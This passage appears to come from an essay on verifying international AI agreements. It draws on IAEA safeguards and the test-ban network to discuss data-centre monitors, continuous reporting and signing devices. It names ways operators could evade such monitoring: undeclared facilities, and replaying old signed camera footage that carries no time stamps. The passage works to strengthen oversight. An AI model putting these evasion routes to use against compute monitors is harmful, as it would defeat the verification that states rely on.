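On these points the IAEA is the closer model, and its record at declared sites is excellent. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under the same agreements, and Iraq used buildings next to declared ones. Cameras in a declared AI data centre would likewise fail to detect an undeclared one across the road.

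After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated additional agreements that let inspectors visit almost any suspicious location. Many states have still not accepted them. An AI agreement should include this access from the start.

The test-ban network is a better model than IAEA inspections for how quickly AI monitors should report. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. An AI data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁵-operation run in three days, so its monitors would have to report continuously.

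Avellar and Grunewald would like to use IAEA-grade cameras in AI data centres, but these are not commercially available. The alternative they suggest has a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not establish whether it records the time or place in its images. If it does not, an operator might be able to replay old footage with a valid signature. Test-ban data includes time stamps to prevent this kind of replay.

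The IAEA model also requires states to trust the agency, because they cannot check its raw data. The United States and China might prefer Simmons's old solution, in which each side supplies its own signing device. Both could put monitors in the same AI data centre and receive the signed hashes at the same time, while the records stayed on site for inspectors.

External monitors could probably be in place sooner than secure chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most important chip features would take six to eight years or more, including about four years for the new chips to become widespread. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on computations in AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install dedicated monitoring hardware.
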